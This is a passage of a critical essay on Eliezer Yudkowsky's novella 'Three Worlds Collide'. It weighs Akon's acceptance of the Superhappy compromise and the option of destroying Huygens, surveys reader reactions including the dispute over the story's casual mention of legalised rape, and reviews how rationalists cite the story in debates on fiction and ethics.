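- **Putting both populations into stasis while small groups negotiated.** A critic said this would be a disadvantage to a species trying to flee. The proposer answered that humans had already lost, and that a pause could at least make the changes more gradual.
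- **Explaining that an ordinary decision-maker is a poor guide to humanity.** Humans can't share skills as her people do, so they might turn to someone exceptional who had found a better solution. The critic liked this point.
- **Warning her that many people would kill themselves.** Another commenter thought this was good negotiating, because it appealed to something the Superhappies actually cared about.

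The warning about suicide seems the most promising of these, since the Superhappies can't ignore suffering. But it might have brought them to Earth sooner rather than softened their terms.

### Was accepting it cooperation?

Akon's view that humanity owes the Superhappies cooperation in return for theirs has some merit. The Superhappies could have imposed their values without changing themselves. Instead they offered to change too, and in the Normal Ending they have begun to do so before they convert anyone on Earth. If weaker species only pretend to accept such offers, stronger ones have less reason to make them.

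But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One commenter on the True Ending pointed out that this condition fails if humans would rather destroy Huygens than live under the compromise. Humans could then be in a true Prisoner's Dilemma only if the Superhappies' cooperative move were something better, such as sharing their technology without altering anyone, which they never offered. Someone who prefers the compromise to losing Huygens may still see a Prisoner's Dilemma here, but they can't use it to justify that preference, because the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if they already have it.

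The two sides are also in very different positions. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, notes that the dilemma is virtually identical for any two persons. This similarity lets each of them expect the other to reason the same way. But the Superhappies can convert humanity whether or not it agrees, while humanity can do nothing comparable to them and can only hide.

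Akon also changes what he means by cooperating. When the Pilot wanted to destroy the Babyeater ship and come back with an army, Akon treated that as defection. When the Lady 3rd tells him that she will probably have to change the Babyeaters by force, he still credits her with cooperating. One commenter complained that the humans were pretending the Superhappies hadn't defected. Another concluded, contrary to Akon, that humans should cooperate with the Babyeaters, who had held their fire, and defect against the Superhappies, who hadn't. Akon could answer that the Superhappies offered compensation and the Pilot didn't. That is a real difference, but the Babyeaters had refused the compensation.

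### The option Akon overlooked

Akon's other argument is that humanity can save itself only by abandoning the Babyeater children. Destroying Huygens instead of the star at the nova would have made that unnecessary. A commenter worked this out from the fifth part, assuming that Huygens was either thinly populated or possible to evacuate. Akon misses this option, and Yudkowsky did too at first. When a reader asked why he had thought of blowing up Earth before he thought of Huygens, Yudkowsky replied that Huygens hadn't crossed his mind, and that he saw it was better as soon as it did.

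So Akon misstated the choice to his officers, which was between the compromise and the deaths of the fifteen billion people of Huygens. One commenter could not imagine preferring those deaths to a change that didn't seem so terrible, however many other humans there were, and doubted that harms to different people simply add up. Another replied that humanity might number fifteen trillion, in which case the compromise could drive more people to suicide than live at Huygens.

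In the Normal Ending, one in four of Akon's crew kill themselves. If all humans did so at the same rate, a population of more than sixty billion, or four systems the size of Huygens, would be enough for the compromise to kill more people than the destruction of Huygens. The story never gives humanity's total population, and one crew is a small sample. When he accepted, Akon also couldn't have known how many people would kill themselves. Still, the compromise is hard to defend as the option that spares lives.

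The destruction of Huygens needn't have killed so many people. One reader proposed evacuating them during the weeks that the Superhappies expected to spend on the Babyeaters. Yudkowsky had already told another reader that waiting eight days would make it practically certain that the Superhappies would turn up. That might justify refusing eight days, but it is a weaker reason for refusing the nine hours that the president of the clearing house demanded.

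A commenter named Anonymous Coward proposed a plan that might have spared Huygens. The crew would wait about a week for a Superhappy fleet to pass through into Babyeater space, then blow up the star at the nova. The fleet could deal with the Babyeaters, humanity would be cut off, and the only humans to die would be the crew. But the ship would have to stay hidden for that week, and the Superhappies would have to send nobody towards Huygens. Anonymous Coward suggested setting off the star early if they headed for the wrong starline. Someone answered that this was like people in the year 800 making assumptions about how modern soldiers would track them down. The objection is fair, but the crew could have discussed the plan before condemning Huygens.

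Escape also means that human children go on suffering, which the Superhappies would notice first. When one reader called the second ending a win for both humans and Babyeaters, someone replied that this ignored those children, who would be suffering for the sake of a philosophy they hadn't yet accepted. Humans could reduce that suffering themselves, but nothing in the story shows that they will. Some readers also doubted that the escape would last, given how fast the Superhappies can expand. Yudkowsky answered that the starlines have no relation to ordinary space, so the species were exceedingly unlikely to meet again.

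None of this means Akon was wrong to say yes. Refusing would probably have changed nothing except to make the crew less likely to get home. His mistake was to think that humanity should then go through with the compromise. But the escape may have depended on that mistake because, as Yudkowsky pointed out to readers, many ways of detecting a lie don't work on someone who believes what he is saying.

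## How did readers respond, and what do rationalists cite the story for?

The fifth part of the story, which Yudkowsky posted on 3 February 2009, ends mid-sentence, with the Confessor's stunner out and his arm already moving. In the first of two continuations, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. Yudkowsky left the second blank and noted that it would become the True Ending only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first ending the next day.

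Yudkowsky said he noticed the second possibility only after writing the first ending. Readers would get the same three remaining parts whatever they said, and the contest would decide only which ending had really happened in the story's world. The format came from visual novels, illustrated text games whose storylines often have two endings. He said these are usually called a True Ending and a Good Ending, or a Normal Ending and a True Ending, depending on which is sadder. A "Normal" ending therefore seems to be the sadder of its pair, and if so, the labels show which ending Yudkowsky preferred.

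One reader assumed the task was just to name someone else for the Confessor to stun. Another doubted that the grand challenge was to contribute "less than four bits" (four bits are enough to pick one person out of sixteen). Many readers picked Akon, for various reasons. One thought the aliens had nearly hacked his mind by using live video instead of text, playing on his emotions, and thinking so fast that he had to answer before he could take anything in. Another wanted him stunned for rushing to a decision with too little information. A third thought he must have gone mad, since he believed that everyone's fate depended on what he alone decided that minute. The Confessor has a different reason in the True Ending. He stuns Akon, who is sane, because Akon is too honest to break his word.

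Some commenters suggested that the Confessor stun the whole room. One thought he should perhaps stun himself, to symbolically commit the ship to something insane.

The second ending requires the Confessor to stun Akon and to have a plan. At least two commenters found the plan, which was to blow up Huygens, so the second ending became the true one. One of those commenters wasn't sure he would go through with it.

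One commenter thought the contest was unfair because only Yudkowsky knew how fast ships travel, whether news can cross a starline without a ship to carry it, and how long a starline lasts after its star explodes. Another saw a problem for any plan. The Lady 3rd Kiritsugu had said that her talks with the Babyeaters failed as predicted. If she can predict humans equally well, the crew face something like Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. She would then have allowed for whatever the Confessor did. The True Ending never addresses this problem, and it works only if she read Akon correctly but failed to anticipate the Confessor.

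### Peter Watts and other early readers

By then the story already had readers outside the blog. In *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, Watts urged his readers to catch up "before the genocide starts". He said it was the kind of 1950s first-contact story that Jonathan Swift might have written with a background in game theory. Yudkowsky later put that line at the top of the novella's introduction. Watts found it remarkable that something so absurd had a serious philosophical purpose, and he liked the aliens' biology. But he was writing too early to have a view on Akon's choice, since the most violent event so far, he noted, was the captain banging his face on a table.

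In the comments under *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, readers debated whether anyone can judge the aliens. One reader thought that the Babyeaters were wrong, because their evolution had left them unable to look at their own morality objectively, and that the Superhappies overreacted to mild human suffering. Another replied that "mild" and "extreme" depend on what a person is used to, and that it is dangerous to treat one's own baseline as universal, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for some people and a hardship for Bill Gates. The first reader answered that he was doing the opposite, because he judged suffering by how bad it is for the one who suffers rather than by how much it revolts an onlooker. He added that the 99% of Babyeaters who get eaten have a point of view too.

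That answer works well against the Babyeaters but less well against the Superhappies, who could say that a human child with a broken finger is also the one who suffers.

Another of Watts's readers didn't believe the humans could know any of this, because their markets had collapsed into nonsense on meeting aliens, yet they had decoded an entire alien archive correctly. One thought the story lost its best question when the Superhappies arrived, because humans no longer had to decide whether to interfere with the Babyeaters if someone else would do it for them. Some readers also complained that the ideas weren't new. One traced the game theory back to Murray Leinster's *First Contact* (1945), and pointed out that the aliens in Iain Banks's *The Algebraist* hunt their own young.

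Reactions on Overcoming Bias were just as mixed. After three parts, one regular said the blog had jumped the shark. A later reader thought the novella was better than *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, and good enough to compete for prizes like the Hugo. Yudkowsky himself described the novella as "widely popular and widely criticized".

### Readers who preferred the Normal Ending

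Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, drew several comments from people who preferred the Superhappies. One said that the story had pushed them further in that direction, and that the internet seems to work fine without physical pain. Another had led a sheltered life, with no stitches and no broken heart, and didn't feel they were missing anything. This reader also argued that humanity will probably meet other advanced species and may not be able to blow up a starline first next time, so it needs powerful allies more than it needs its aches and pains.

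Other readers were concerned less with pain than with the killing needed to escape the Superhappies' changes. HughRistik, another commenter on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, wondered while reading whether losing suffering and eating non-sentient babies was bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people. He thought this ambiguity was great in a story but bad for conveying a clear moral. He still didn't side with the Superhappies, because he expected that removing pain and negative emotion from a human brain would change the rest of it too, and that the result wouldn't be human.

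A newer reader of the blog took up his point and suggested that people there were especially likely to miss the danger, because they had already thought about how to reduce suffering safely and assumed that the Superhappies had the same plan. The worry is reasonable, but it relies on facts about brains that the story doesn't supply. In the story, Akon expects art, love and stories to survive the change, and nobody shows that he is wrong.

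A commenter on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* who disagreed with the destruction of Huygens thought the ending could backfire, because readers not yet convinced by Yudkowsky's way of reasoning might conclude that it must be faulty if it leads to this ending. The commenter also asked why escape should be worth the lives at Huygens but not worth destroying Earth and scattering the colonies, and found no argument for that distinction in the story or the essays before it.

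One reader agreed with Yudkowsky that he had put the Superhappies' case in the best light, but thought he had not done the same for their ending. The Normal Ending has one part, mostly about how horrible everyone finds the future, whereas the True Ending has two parts, the clever use of the prediction markets, and most of the character development. To this reader it felt like a blatant statement that "this is the future that we don't want". It is hard to disagree, given the suicides and the dead children. They are good evidence of how people would feel about the change beforehand, but the story hardly describes life afterwards, which is what the Superhappies are offering.

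### The passage on non-consensual sex

A short exchange in the fourth part, in which Akon tries not to smile at how the legalisation of rape had horrified the Confessor's generation, dominated the comments. One reader sided almost entirely with the Superhappies, arguing in part that humans who had legalised rape were hardly moral themselves.

Many readers tried to work out what kind of society could think like this. Some guessed that everyone had perfect personal security, or that sex had become like conversation, which people may start without asking. Others noticed that Akon imagines a woman forcing herself on a man who has teased her, and never the reverse. One objected that the rule would be unworkable, since a person could block someone's way down a corridor by demanding sex, and a hundred people might want the same person at once. Years later, another commenter rejected the comparison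 with conversation because talking to an unwilling person doesn't require force.

The more serious complaint was that the story treated rape too lightly. One woman wrote that Yudkowsky should have thought about rape as a means of torturing and dominating women before casually including it in a badly explained line. Another commenter said the choice was bound to make many women too uncomfortable to treat it as a pure hypothetical, while the typical male geek could do so easily. This commenter had seen several men pose similar thought experiments on blogs, but never with a premise that would be harder on men.

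Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he thought of the story's society as having redrawn the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them. There would still be a place where "no" meant no, though he conceded that he had written none of this into the story. He also admitted to a hidden motive, which was an entirely different story he had in mind. The chapter now ends with a note that continuing after someone says "no" is rape in real life, and that he supports the law on this.

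Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on video, which he filmed on 11 December 2009 according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he says the passage may seem grafted on because it came from a story set in another world, where tradition rather than law governs duelling, theft and non-consensual sex. In that world, theft is a feat of cleverness, though no one would ever steal a book.

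Yudkowsky wanted a culture clash between the characters' past and their present, and to see whether he could get away with this one. Theft wouldn't work because Akon's society has private property, and duelling wouldn't work because its medicine isn't good enough to make wounds trivial. He added that people in Akon's time are stronger, less afraid and generally more ethical, so less likely to abuse such a freedom.

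This explains where the passage came from, but it also supports much of the complaint. The details that were supposed to make the custom tolerable are in the other story or in Yudkowsky's head, so readers of "Three Worlds Collide" see only the word "rape" and Akon's amusement.

Some readers defended the passage as part of the story's argument. One said it is supposed to be abhorrent, because it shows a human value that has already changed and makes people think about what letting the Superhappies change more would mean. Another used it to criticize the humans, arguing that a society that lets one person impose his idea of fun on another has given up the principle of autonomy, so it can't reasonably appeal to that principle when the Superhappies do the same. Nobody in the story raises this point during the negotiations.

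*Reciprocity, pt. 2*, a 2026 episode of the podcast HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality, lists the Confessor chapter among its sources. The podcast is critical of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and the episode concerns a scene in which Draco Malfoy casually discusses raping a girl. The host, Anthea, says that a writer can have legitimate reasons to include rape in a story, but she finds that scene unnecessary and inappropriate. MinibearRex had earlier reposted the Confessor chapter on LessWrong for a second discussion, with a summary that says only that Akon "receives a history lesson". The repost drew one comment.

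### What people use the story to argue

Yudkowsky was the first to build an argument on the story's reception. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, he contends that fiction can be a valid moral argument as well as a persuasive one. His example is *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the 1852 novel against slavery. By making readers feel a slave's suffering, the novel engages the sympathy that he thinks their moral judgment depends on. This would be deceptive if slaves had no feelings, but they did. He also thinks that stories are harder to abuse than abstractions, because writing a believable story in which slavery is good for the slave is much more difficult than asserting that it is.

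In a comment on the last part of the story, Hanson (2009) said he couldn't see how it helped people overcome bias any more than other fictional dilemmas do. Still unpersuaded, he later commented under *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* that the question is whether readers can trust an author, given how much propaganda there is in similar-looking stories, not whether the author believes his story will improve their morals.

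Yvain, another commenter there, argued that sympathy for someone harmed by a policy doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Yvain's example was a novel about a girl who dies in a sweatshop. It would be as moving as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, but the case for banning sweatshops is much more complicated, and the arguments on the other side are hard to turn into a novel. This seems right, but only as a limit on what one story can prove. The limit applies less to *Three Worlds Collide* than to most fiction because the Superhappies argue their side at length, but their ending has the weakness the earlier reader pointed out. In 2013 MinibearRex reposted the essay too, with a summary that kept Yudkowsky's conclusion and left out the objections.

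One commenter on the fifth part applied the story to Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The commenter was considering the idea of destroying the Babyeaters before their values could enter the compromise. By the same logic, anyone who expects other people's extrapolated values to differ from their own has a reason to kill those people before the AI is strong enough to prevent it, unless its designers have arranged for it to punish such killings. The commenter disliked this conclusion, but it is a problem for any scheme that combines the values of whoever is still alive.

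The story's aliens and its Confessor come up in these arguments much more than Akon does. *What do the baby eaters tell us about ethics*, a LessWrong post, finds no mind-independent moral facts in the story and asks what its "naturalistic metaethics" amounts to. The puzzle arises because philosophers often use "moral naturalism" for the view that such facts exist, whereas Yudkowsky ties moral truth to what humans care about. The post also suggests that many disputes between humans are like disputes between humans and Babyeaters, such as when a religious person and an atheist talk about God. That comparison probably goes too far, because a believer and an atheist disagree about whether something exists, while the crew and the Babyeaters agree on what happens to the children.

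In another LessWrong exchange, a commenter called the story a great read but found its humans unrealistic. He expected real people to be extremely indignant about the Babyeaters but to do nothing beyond condemning them. The other person asked how he explained violent conflicts over religion and ideology, and he answered that their causes were generally economic. Akon and the Confessor have much the same disagreement in the story, and the commenter is on the Confessor's side.
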